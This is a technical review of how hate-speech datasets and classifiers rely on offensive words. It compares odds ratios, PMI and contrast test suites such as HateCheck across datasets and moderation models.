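| | Founta | Davidson | AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed-word share | 32% | 99% | 15% |
| Harmful, with a listed word | 26,428 of 31,945 (83%) | 20,571 of 24,563 (84%) | 1,471 of 2,054 (72%) |
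| Harmful, without a listed word | 5,687 of 68,051 (8%) | 49 of 220 (22%) | 3,169 of 12,046 (26%) |
| Odds ratio | 52 | 18 | 7 |
| Chi-squared (three classes) | 57,343 | 619 | 1,831 |
| Cramér's V (three classes) | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Founta's labels follow the words most closely on either measure of association. Davidson comes second by odds ratio but last by Cramér's V.

The reason is that all but 220 of the 24,783 tweets in Davidson's dataset contain a listed word. If all 220 were harmless, the odds ratio would be infinite, but V for harmful against harmless would be only 0.21, because the presence of a listed word can't help to tell the other 24,563 tweets apart. The actual V, 0.15, is 73% of that maximum. Founta's V is 75% of the highest value its totals allow, and AbuseEval's is 58%, so by this measure the datasets rank in the same order as they do by odds ratio.

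Yin and Zubiaga describe Davidson's dataset as the least keyword-dependent of the three, and suggest that its annotators relied less on words because their instructions warned them against it. The warning may have helped, but the low V is poor evidence of that, because V would have been low whatever the annotators did.

The odds ratio is better for comparing how labels treat listed words, because it doesn't depend on how common those words are. V is better for judging how much a classifier could gain from the words in a particular dataset. Neither is reliable when one group is tiny. For example, Davidson's odds ratio depends on 220 tweets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 25.

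Merging "abusive" with "offensive" also hides differences between labels. In Davidson's dataset, 10% of the tweets without a listed word have the label "hate speech", compared with 5.7% of those with one. Listed words are therefore associated with lower, not higher, odds of that label (odds ratio about 0.55), although only 22 hateful tweets lack a listed word. Most of the listed words in this dataset are in tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful. An audit should report each label separately before merging any.

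### A different list, a different answer

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) splits its word list into three parts and measures how each correlates with the harmful label. It uses Pearson correlation, which equals Cramér's V when both variables are binary and positively related.

| Part of the list | Founta | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 0.67 | 0.26 |
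| Slurs and other possibly offensive words for minorities | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Identity terms | 0.04 | 0.03 |

When Yin and Zubiaga's list is split up, Davidson's labels no longer look independent of words. The correlation for slurs alone is more than twice the V for the full list, because many of the tweets contain a swear word but no slur, or a slur but no swear word.

Slurs predict a harmful label almost perfectly in Founta's dataset, but they are too rare to account for most of the harmful tweets. Their correlation with the label is 0.26, much lower than that of swearing, which is another case of the ceiling effect. Only about 4% of the tweets contain a word from the slur list, so the correlation could not be much above 0.27 even if every one of them were labelled harmful. Zhou and colleagues also report a classifier's error rates on 553 test tweets with these words, which imply that only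 14 of the 553 were labelled harmless.

The figures for identity terms are also low partly because the terms are rare. They are averages over a whole list, so a word such as "gay" could be strongly associated with the harmful label even if "female" was not.

### A classifier that knows only the list

Another way to audit a dataset is to test how well a classifier does using only the word list. The simplest version labels a text harmful if it contains a listed word and harmless otherwise. If this classifier does well, a high score on the dataset doesn't prove that a more complicated model uses anything beyond the listed words.

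The accuracy has to be compared with that of a classifier that gives every text the more common label. The figures below are again calculated from Yin and Zubiaga's counts.

| | Founta | Davidson | AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always giving the more common label | 67.9% | 83.2% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy of the word list | 88.8% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Harmful tweets that the list catches | 82.3% | 99.8% | 31.7% |
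| Harmless tweets that the list flags | 8.1% | 95.9% | 6.2% |

On Founta's data, the list cuts errors from 32,115 to 11,204. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on a version of this dataset without spam and reached 94.2% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but a list that ignores context closes most of the accuracy gap between guessing and the trained model.

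In Davidson's data, the list's F1 score of 0.91 for harmful tweets is misleading because flagging every tweet gives the same score. In AbuseEval, the list flags few harmless tweets but misses more than two-thirds of the harmful ones, so a classifier needs other evidence to do well.

Zhou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on parts of their list. On Founta's data, the classifier given only identity terms was 63% accurate, no better than labelling every tweet harmless, and the one given only slurs was 67% accurate. Neither kind of word occurs often enough to raise accuracy much by itself.

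A broader baseline learns from all the words in a dataset. *TF-IDF* gives each text a score for every word, which is higher if the word is frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. A simple classifier learns how much weight to give each score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that such a classifier, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a toxicity dataset. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector that used a language model's internal activity reached 0.95.

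The gap is small, and the paper attributes the baseline's success to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs. But the classifier could also use topic words, like the "football" and "commentator" that Wiegand and colleagues found in an earlier dataset. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.84 with 500 labelled examples instead of about 5,000. Unlike a ready-made word list, a word-based classifier can only use words that appear in its labelled examples.

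### Finding the words responsible

A list can only find associations with words that somebody thought to put on it. To find the rest, an auditor can score every word in the dataset by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the harmful label:

PMI = log₂ [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

The denominator is how often the word and the label would occur together by chance. A PMI of 0 means they are unrelated, and a PMI of 1 means they occur together twice as often as chance would predict.

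Of the ten invented messages from the beginning, five contain "damn", four are harmful, and three are harmful and contain "damn". The PMI of "damn" is log₂ [0.3 / (0.5 × 0.4)], or about 0.58. "Kitchen" appears in only one message, but that message is harmful, so the word's PMI is 1.32. By this measure, "kitchen" is a better sign of harm than "damn".

In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) used PMI to rank words and word fragments in four English hate-speech datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They adjusted the formula to favour strong associations and set negative values to zero. For Twitter, they used Founta's data and counted only "hateful" tweets as hate. The top ten for this dataset included part of a reclaimed slur, but also "Trump", "people", "RT" (for a retweet) and the marker that replaces usernames.

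When Ramponi and Tonelli averaged the rankings from the four datasets, the top item was the plural ending "s". Five of the top ten were identity terms, such as "white" and "women", and only one was part of a slur. An audit using a list of slurs and profanity would have missed nearly all ten. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that every new dataset come with an "artifacts statement" giving at least the ten most predictive words, the definition of each label and the method used to rank the words.

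Researchers often require a minimum count to keep rare words out of such rankings. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which describes a system for detecting toxicity in gaming chat, uses the plain share of a word's messages that have a given label. A word counts as a strong indicator if the share is at least 80% and the word occurs at least five times. Slurs against social groups had a share of 100% for the hate class. However, five occurrences is a low minimum, because a word that is hateful only 55% of the time would still be hateful in all five messages about one time in 20.

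Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), in *[MASK]ED*, used a normalised version of PMI on a collection of 13 datasets with about half a million texts, and then used such scores to look for wrong labels. One of their rules finds the highest-scoring word in a text and gives the text the label that word appears with most often in the whole collection.

This is a sensible way to choose texts for a person to reread, which Niaouri and colleagues also suggest, but using it to correct labels automatically could damage the dataset. If most texts with a particular slur are hateful, a victim's account of being called the slur could be relabeled "hateful" too. The labels would then follow the words even more closely, and the dataset would lose the exceptions that a classifier most needs to learn from.

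### Is every predictive word suspect?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A model that relies on the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews has learned how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review, rather than how words combine to make meaning.

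They use a simple model to show how such correlations arise. Imagine a pool of texts in which half of those containing a certain word are harmful. Someone draws texts from the pool to build a dataset, but whenever a harmless text with the word comes up, they reject it with probability r and draw again. In the finished dataset, the harmful share of texts with the word is:

P(harmful, given the word) = 1 / (2 − r)

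With no rejection the share is 50%, and with r = 0.8 it is 83%. Collecting more texts in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

Gardner and colleagues detect it with a *z-statistic*, which takes account of both how lopsided a word is and how often it occurs:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p is the share of the word's n occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word made no difference. If half of all texts are harmful, a word that occurs four times, always in harmful texts, has a PMI of 1 but a z of only 2. A word that occurs 2,500 times, 60% of them in harmful texts, has a PMI of 0.26 and a z of 10. Testing thousands of words will produce some high scores by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the size of the vocabulary. For the 28,000 words in their main example, the threshold is about 5, so only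 the second word passes.

That example was SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. Far more words passed the test than a PMI ranking would have picked out, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single words on their own. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z for that label than for words with a low z. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points. The researchers caution that a model might treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

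Eisenstein and Joshi et al. both object that some words do help determine the label, and this is especially true of slurs. A slur would carry no information about the label only if texts containing it were harmful exactly as often as texts without it. We should not expect this of a word usually used to insult a group, and a dataset built to make it true would misrepresent how people use the word.

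Eisenstein also shows that a word can have no correlation with the label and still affect it. Suppose half of all texts are harmful, and half of the texts containing a certain slur are harmful while the other half are friendly. The slur's odds ratio would be 1 and its z-statistic 0, but removing it from an attack could still change that text's label. So an audit that finds no association between a word and the label doesn't show that a classifier can ignore the word.

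Much of the disagreement is about what a system is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps a system whose only job is to sort reviews accurately, but they object to treating its score as evidence that it understands language. Moderators want accurate sorting, so they have reason to let a system count a slur as evidence of harm. They also have reason to worry about harmless posts that contain a slur, because such posts often come from the people the slur targets.

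Ramponi and Tonelli sort predictive words by hand. "Authentic" words, such as slurs, profanity and "kill", may carry real information about hate, while "spurious" ones, such as "Muslim" or "RT", should not. Two annotators sorted the 200 highest-ranked words and fragments with a kappa of 0.69, which rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. This is a sensible way to decide which associations to investigate first. But it classifies words regardless of how they are used, and it counts reclaimed slurs as authentic, so it can't identify the texts in which an authentic word is misleading.

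### What BERT learned from the three datasets

Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on all three. The model classified each text as "abuse", "offensive" or "normal". The table shows its average F1 score over the three classes.

| Trained on | Tested on Founta | Tested on Davidson | Tested on AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Davidson | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
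| AbuseEval | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| The two datasets not used for testing | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

When the training and test tweets came from the same dataset, the models tended to label harmful tweets as normal if they contained no listed word, and harmless tweets as offensive if they contained one. The first mistake was more common in every dataset. Since the list omits many open insults, the models probably missed some plain abuse as well as implicit hate.

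The Founta model most often mislabeled harmless tweets containing listed words as harmful, followed by the AbuseEval model and then, much less often, the Davidson model. Ranking the datasets by Cramér's V gives the same order, but ranking them by odds ratio does not. The share of harmful tweets among those with listed words doesn't explain the pattern either, since it is almost the same in Founta's data (83%) and Davidson's (84%).

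A likely reason is that 96% of the harmless tweets in Davidson's dataset contain a listed word, compared with 8% in Founta's and 6% in AbuseEval. The Davidson model was trained on thousands of harmless tweets with swear words and slurs, so it had to use other features to distinguish them from offensive ones. Three datasets are too few to show that V predicts false alarms in general, but the result suggests that a high share of texts with listed words can be useful if annotators have labelled enough of those texts harmless.

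The Davidson model sometimes classified normal tweets without a listed word as offensive, which the other two models seldom did. It also often misclassified explicit abuse as merely offensive language, the class that contains most of the listed words in its training data.

All three models did worse on tweets from another dataset, and harmful tweets without a listed word were still among the hardest to classify. The models trained on Davidson's and Founta's data each did fairly well on the other dataset, but mainly on offensive tweets with listed words, which are common in both. They did poorly on the rest, which the average scores obscured. On offensive tweets without a listed word, training on Davidson's data and testing on Founta's worked better than the reverse. That comparison is unreliable because Davidson's entire dataset has only 27 such tweets, and the test portion has even fewer.

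Training on two datasets and testing on the third gave slightly better results than training on the better of the two alone when the test set was Founta or AbuseEval, but not when it was Davidson. Most of the improvement was on abusive tweets, which suggests that combining datasets helped more with differing definitions of abuse than with missing words.

Far stronger models have since replaced BERT, but 2026 tests by Sabadin and colleagues show that they still make both kinds of mistake. However, the association between words and labels in any one dataset is a weaker guide to how a model behaves when it has learned from many sources.

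### Separating harm, sampling and annotators' habits

An odds ratio of 52 between the words and the labels could have several causes. People may use the listed words mostly to attack others. The researchers may have collected the words mainly from hostile texts, as Founta's team did when it added tweets that had both a listed word and a strongly negative tone. Or annotators may have reacted to the words without considering how the writer used them. Joshi and colleagues note that a word's real effect on the label and an accident of data collection often occur together.

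Comparing datasets seldom shows why labels follow words more closely in one than in another, because the datasets differ in too many ways. Yin and Zubiaga attribute the strong association between words and labels in Founta's dataset partly to brief definitions and untrained annotators. They cite a tweet that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way and is labelled "hateful", while similar tweets in Davidson's dataset are consistently labelled "offensive". This is good evidence that the two groups of annotators treated the slur differently, but it doesn't show how much of the odds ratio is due to annotators, since the datasets also contain different tweets.

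Relabelling the same texts removes that problem, and AbuseEval does this with OLID's tweets. The odds ratio is 7.1 when "offensive" and "abusive" tweets both count as harmful, but 2.7 when only "abusive" ones do. The tweets and the listed words are the same in both cases, so sampling can't explain the drop. The new rules covered abuse instead of offence, and experts applied them instead of paid online workers, so either change could be responsible. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign similar annotators to the old or new rules.

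*The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of the label source in a different field, stress detection. On tweets labelled by people, a classifier that used writing style had a higher F1 score than one that used short strings of letters (0.70 against 0.66). On tweets labelled automatically, from users' own statements that they had a mental-health diagnosis, the letter-based classifier did slightly better (0.52 against 0.50). Both sets came from Twitter, so differences between platforms can't explain the result. But Hassan had removed stress-related keywords from the human-labelled set, which alone could have lowered the letter-based classifier's score there. An audit of offensive words would need to leave those words in both sets.

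Rereading posts can also show how reliable the original labels are. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a model had disagreed with the label. They judged 335 of the labels (56%) doubtful. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. Because the researchers reread only these disagreements, the 56% doesn't measure label quality in the other 1,325 posts in the test set. A fair check would include a random sample of posts where the model and the label agree, because the model and the annotators may have relied on the same word.

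To find out how a particular word affects labels, researchers can change only that word and have annotators label both versions without knowing which is the original. If "that was a damn good film" gets a harmful label and "that was a very good film" does not, the annotators are reacting to the swear word. Researchers can also run the same pairs through a trained classifier to see whether it relies on the word. Under strong simplifying assumptions, Gardner and colleagues show that using edited texts as training data removes associations between words and labels if the edits change the correct label about half the time. Most of these associations disappeared in a set of questions where edits involving a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, but not in a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label.

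Slurs are harder to test this way than swear words. Replacing a slur with a neutral identity term can remove the contempt as well as the word, so a different label may be correct. Annotators still have to judge whether each version is harmful, and those who disagree about the original will often disagree about the edited version.

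## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on words

Word-label associations show only what a classifier could have learned, so researchers also test the trained classifier itself.

### Comparing texts with and without a word

The quickest test is to divide the existing test texts by whether they contain a listed word, then calculate error rates for each group. Yin and Zubiaga did this with their BERT models and found errors in both groups.

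Measuring AUROC separately for the comments containing each word can miss a model's bias against one of those words. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that gives every comment containing "short" too high a score. Among those comments, the toxic ones still score higher than the harmless ones, so AUROC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". When all the comments are combined, AUROC falls to 0.79 because harmless comments with "short" outscore toxic comments without it.

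A bigger weakness is that texts containing a certain word differ from other texts in other ways too. Dixon and colleagues' classifiers were sensitive to comment length, and toxic comments tended to be shorter in the Wikipedia data they studied. If harmless comments containing "gay" were also short, length could explain some of the false positives.

### Changing one word

Swapping one word or name in a sentence tests how much a classifier's score depends on it. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. The sentences are equally hostile, so the difference must come from the names.

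A change in score is harder to interpret when the replaced word is offensive. In an invented example, a classifier flags any text scoring above 0.5 as hateful, and a researcher replaces a slur with "plumber" in two sentences.

| Original sentence | Score | Score with "plumber" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get off this bus, you f****t." | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.78 |
| "He called me a f****t on the bus." | 0.91 | 0.13 | −0.78 |

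The slur has the same effect on both scores. In the first sentence the swap removes the hate, so the score should fall. The second sentence is a victim's account and attacks nobody in either version, so the original score of 0.91 is a false positive. The swap shows that the slur caused the high score, but the researcher also needs the correct label for each version to know whether the classifier made a mistake.

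A classifier may rely on a word even if deleting it doesn't change the score. If a sentence contains two slurs, for example, deleting one may make no difference because the other is enough to keep the score high. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google company, made early and influential use of swaps. They had trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. If toxic comments were as common in the training data as in the test data (9.6%), more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

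To measure the effect, the researchers put identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate for each term (FPRₜ) with the rate for all the sentences (FPR):

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |FPR − FPRₜ|

A total of 0 means that the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often whichever term they contain. A classifier that flagged every sentence would also score 0, so this score doesn't show that a classifier is accurate.

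The original classifier's total was 74.1, apparently summed over ten training runs. The researchers then added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the terms most over-represented in toxic comments, and the total fell to 52.9. When they added the same number of random passages instead, it was 77.7. The two versions differed only in which harmless passages they included, so this is good evidence that a shortage of harmless examples containing these terms had caused many of the false positives. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

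This classifier is now outdated, but the experiment is still a useful example because it tests the suspected cause of the error as well as the error itself. Dixon and colleagues also point out that the consequences of the error depend on how a site uses the scores. A site that deletes high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss being gay. A site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, might publish comments about being gay sooner.

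### Swear words and grammar in African American English

Classifiers trained on Davidson's and Founta's datasets flag African American English more often than white-aligned English. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, asked whether the cause was swear words or grammar. They trained one BERT model on each dataset and ran both on 50,000 tweets that software had rated at least 90% likely to be in African American English.

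They then replaced swear words and slurs in about 6,000 tweets with milder words, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for a reclaimed slur. The table shows how the two models classified the tweets.

| Tweets | Davidson model: hateful | Davidson model: offensive | Founta model: hateful | Founta model: abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| About 6,000 with swear words or slurs | 2.5% | 96.2% | 27.9% | 67.8% |
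| The same tweets, reworded | 1.9% | 64.1% | 5.5% | 51.0% |

The offensive words clearly had a large effect. But the models still flagged 66% and 57% of the reworded tweets, more than twice the rates for all 50,000. Some of the rewording was incomplete. Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the reworded tweets by hand and found that 78% kept their meaning and had no swear words left. In one tweet, a swear word remained inside a hashtag, and the Davidson model changed its label from "offensive" to "hateful".

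Some of the swaps also changed the tone. In a tweet warning that "these b***hes" mean no good, the researchers replaced the insult with "people", which removes the contempt for women, so a lower score may be correct. Because the tweets had no labels for hate or abuse, the study measures how much the words affected the models' decisions, but not how many of those decisions were wrong. Harris and colleagues argue that few of the tweets were truly hateful, because they were still online after Twitter's moderation.

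To test the effect of grammar, the researchers listed phrases typical of the dialect, including "finna" (about to) and "be" for something that happens regularly, as in "he be working out". They sorted the phrases into four categories. The Davidson model labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, almost the same as its rate for all the tweets. The researchers concluded that these kinds of grammar had little effect.

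The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence about swear words. The researchers compared different tweets, all in African American English, instead of rewriting the grammar of the same ones. The result suggests that tweets with these phrases don't score higher than other tweets in the dialect, but other features of the dialect could still raise the scores. Some of the phrases also contain a slur or swear word, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of grammar from that of word choice.

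### Scoring each word's contribution

Swaps test only the words that a researcher thinks of changing. *Attribution methods* instead divide a classifier's score among all the words in a text. In a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, each word's share is its weight. A neural network combines words in complicated ways, so there is no single correct way to divide its score.

One common method, *integrated gradients*, gradually turns a blank input into the real text. It records how much each word's part of the input changes the score at each small step, then adds up each word's changes. The totals for all the words sum to the difference between the real text's score and the blank input's score. For example, if "He called me a f****t on the bus" scores 0.91 and a blank input scores 0.05, the method might assign 0.80 to the slur, −0.04 to "called" and 0.10 to the other words combined,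 for a total of 0.86.

A researcher can do this for thousands of texts and find influential words that aren't on any list. But a large contribution is as ambiguous as a large change in a swap test, because the slur would probably also get most of the credit in a real attack. The results also depend on what counts as a blank input. When the harm comes from a combination of words, such as a swear word aimed at "you women", methods can divide the credit differently.

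Researchers sometimes compare the words that most influenced a classifier's decision with the words that annotators highlighted, such as those in HateXplain. Agreement is reassuring only if the annotators were right. An annotator and a classifier could both pick out the slur in a victim's account of abuse and wrongly label the account hateful.

Another approach is to look for words that influence a model trained on one dataset but not models trained on others. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this works only if the shortcut is missing from at least one dataset, which they think is rare when datasets share annotation practices. The objection is stronger for hate speech because many hate-speech datasets also share word lists.

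### HateCheck's contrast pairs

A suite of contrast pairs avoids the problem of unknown labels because its creators write each text to have a clear one. Paul Röttger and colleagues built *HateCheck* in late 2020 to find specific weaknesses that don't show in an overall score. They drew up 59 possible tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The interviewees' most common concern was that systems flag people who quote hate speech to condemn it.

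The team kept 29 tests whose sentences could be clearly labelled, and left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Eighteen tests each cover a particular form of hateful expression. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. The researchers produced most of the sentences by inserting seven target groups into templates, and wrote 406 individually.

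Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 sentences. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.93), and for 99.4% of sentences at least four of the five chose the intended label. The team removed the other 22 sentences and all others made from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

The systems tested were two BERT models, trained on Davidson's and Founta's datasets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. For the BERT models, every label except "hateful" was merged into a single non-hateful class. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

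| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with profanity | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Both sides of each contrast need to be tested. SiftNinja's perfect score on harmless profanity means little because the system missed nearly all the hate expressed with profanity. The other three systems did well on both, so they were not simply reacting to swear words.

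With slurs, however, each system flagged reclaimed uses at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective, for instance, flagged 72% of the reclaimed uses and 66% of the hateful ones. The two tests contain different mixes of slurs, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that any of the systems could tell the uses apart.

Sabadin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. People often swear for emphasis in harmless posts, so the data contains many examples of this, but few of slurs used in solidarity. Merging the labels probably helped too, because most of the swearing in Davidson's dataset is labelled "offensive", which became "non-hateful" for this test. A classifier trained to detect offensive language could fail on the same sentences.

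The Davidson model correctly classified 17 of the 19 sentences with a reclaimed slur for Black people, while the Founta model got all 19 wrong. Both are BERT models, so the difference probably comes from their training data. Davidson's annotators were more lenient towards friendly uses of that slur than towards homophobic slurs, and the Davidson model failed on all 32 sentences with either of two reclaimed slurs for gay men.

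However, the Davidson model could have got 17 of 19 right without recognising reclaimed use. It may have learned that this slur is rarely hateful, which would be another lexical shortcut. To find out, researchers would need to compare these results with its results on hateful sentences that contain the same slur.

The suite can also test identity terms, because many sentences differ only in the group they name. The Davidson model correctly classified 35% of the sentences naming women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. These results are also dated, but *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four newer language models on HateCheck. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. The models' errors still varied by group. One model missed 32 hateful statements about women, including "I really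 can't stand women like you."

### Adding an offensive class

HateCheck has only two labels, so it cannot test whether a classifier confuses hate with ordinary rudeness. *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, a master's thesis by Kim (2025), introduces HateCheck-XR, which labels sentences as hateful, offensive or clean. Kim added sentences from an earlier extension of HateCheck, and three annotators relabelled 254 sentences that might be offensive. All three agreed on 72% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. The new suite has 2,563 hateful, 379 offensive and 913 clean sentences.

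Kim trained RoBERTa on Davidson's dataset. The model's average F1 score over the three classes was 0.76 on Davidson's test tweets and 0.37 on HateCheck-XR. It also made a different kind of error on HateCheck-XR.

| How the model classified hateful texts | Davidson test tweets | HateCheck-XR |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 43% | 33% |
| Offensive | 49% | 22% |
| Clean | 8% | 45% |

We would expect this drop from a model that relies on offensive words. Nearly all of Davidson's hateful tweets contain a listed word, but only 284 of HateCheck-XR's hateful sentences come from the tests of slurs and profanity. The drop could also have other causes, because HateCheck-XR's sentences are structured differently from tweets and about 30% of the hateful ones have altered spelling. Across five training runs, the share of hateful sentences that the model found had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points,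 so a small difference between two classifiers on this suite could be due to chance.

In another experiment, Kim removed the offensive tweets from the training data, leaving only hateful and clean ones. The model then had an average F1 score of 0.93 on test tweets of those two kinds. But when Kim put the offensive tweets back into the test, the model classified 81% of them as hateful, and its precision for hate fell from 0.93 to 0.08. Offensive tweets share hostility as well as vocabulary with hateful ones, so words may not explain all of these errors. Still, the experiment shows that a classifier can score well on a dataset without difficult non-hateful examples and then perform very poorly when they are included.

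### Finding shortcuts and checking them

Contrast pairs test weaknesses that researchers already suspect. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, searches for unknown ones and then checks whether a classifier depends on them. They tried it on toxicity data, using models trained on about 269,000 comments from a collection called CivilComments. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any text for the pattern.
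2. The software keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. For each pattern linked to toxicity, it checks whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments more often when they contain the pattern.
4. A language model rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
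5. The software measures how far the classifier's probability of "toxic" falls.

The search narrowed 1,695 candidate patterns to ten. Removing each of the ten lowered the toxicity probability in both BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives some of the drops for BERT.

| Pattern removed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, racial or religious groups | 52.1 |
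| Words for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

The large drops for identity terms suggest that the problem Dixon and colleagues described persists in classifiers trained on newer data. The top ten words in a simpler search, which ranked single words by PMI, were all insults.

These drops probably overstate the effect of each pattern, because the rewriting removed all the patterns in a comment at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern at a time, and all of the ten patterns except interjections passed.

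The result for insults needs more caution than the result for identity terms. A person checked 50 of the rewritten comments and judged that the label was still correct for 49. But a comment can be milder without the word "idiot" and still be toxic, so some of the fall in the score may be justified. Rating the severity of each version would show how much of the fall is justified.

UNMASK doesn't confirm every pattern it finds. On two collections of film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the opinion hardly changed BERT's answers. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Its main limitation is that it misses anything a short program cannot detect, such as sarcasm or a writer's general style.

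### Are written test cases too artificial?

HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. One researcher wrote most of them and two colleagues reviewed them. Results on such sentences may not apply to real posts.

The annotators could flag sentences as unrealistic, but they flagged only 23 of the 3,901, and none more than once. This is weak evidence that the sentences are typical, because the option was meant for problems such as nonsense. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often a system errs on a platform, because reclaimed slurs may be much rarer or more common there than in the suite.

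A classifier that flags "We fought hard for q***r rights", a test sentence from HateCheck, is wrong even if people usually phrase the thought differently. Passing a test is less informative because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, it shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness.

The correct labels for real posts are often unclear. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators disagreed substantially about an earlier test set, which was built from social media posts and included reclaimed slurs. Tests on real posts have still given results similar to HateCheck's. Perspective had the same trouble with reclaimed slurs in Kurrek's Reddit comments. On *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, two other trained classifiers gave their highest toxicity scores to examples with reclaimed slurs, although they scored some other slang just as high.

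A test suite can also miss a problem because it has no test for it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten more languages but omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A classifier could pass every test in one of those languages and still mishandle reclaimed slurs.

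## Testing language models and deployed moderation systems

Newer moderation systems start from a large language model, whose training text includes far more ordinary uses of offensive words than any hate-speech dataset. Some are guard models, which get extra training on harmful and harmless examples, and others are general-purpose models given the moderation rules as written instructions. Their broader training could make them rely less on individual words, but they could also learn associations between words and labels from the datasets used to build them. The newest tests appeared in autumn 2026, but most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

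### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The word list was the conservative version of HurtLex without its most common words. The guard models were PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers took sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual extension. For each language, about 140 express implicit hate and 882 to 973 are harmless but look like hate. The harmless ones include sentences that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, reject a hateful claim, swear for emphasis or name a group. The English set also includes reclaimed slurs. The table shows the English results.

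| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
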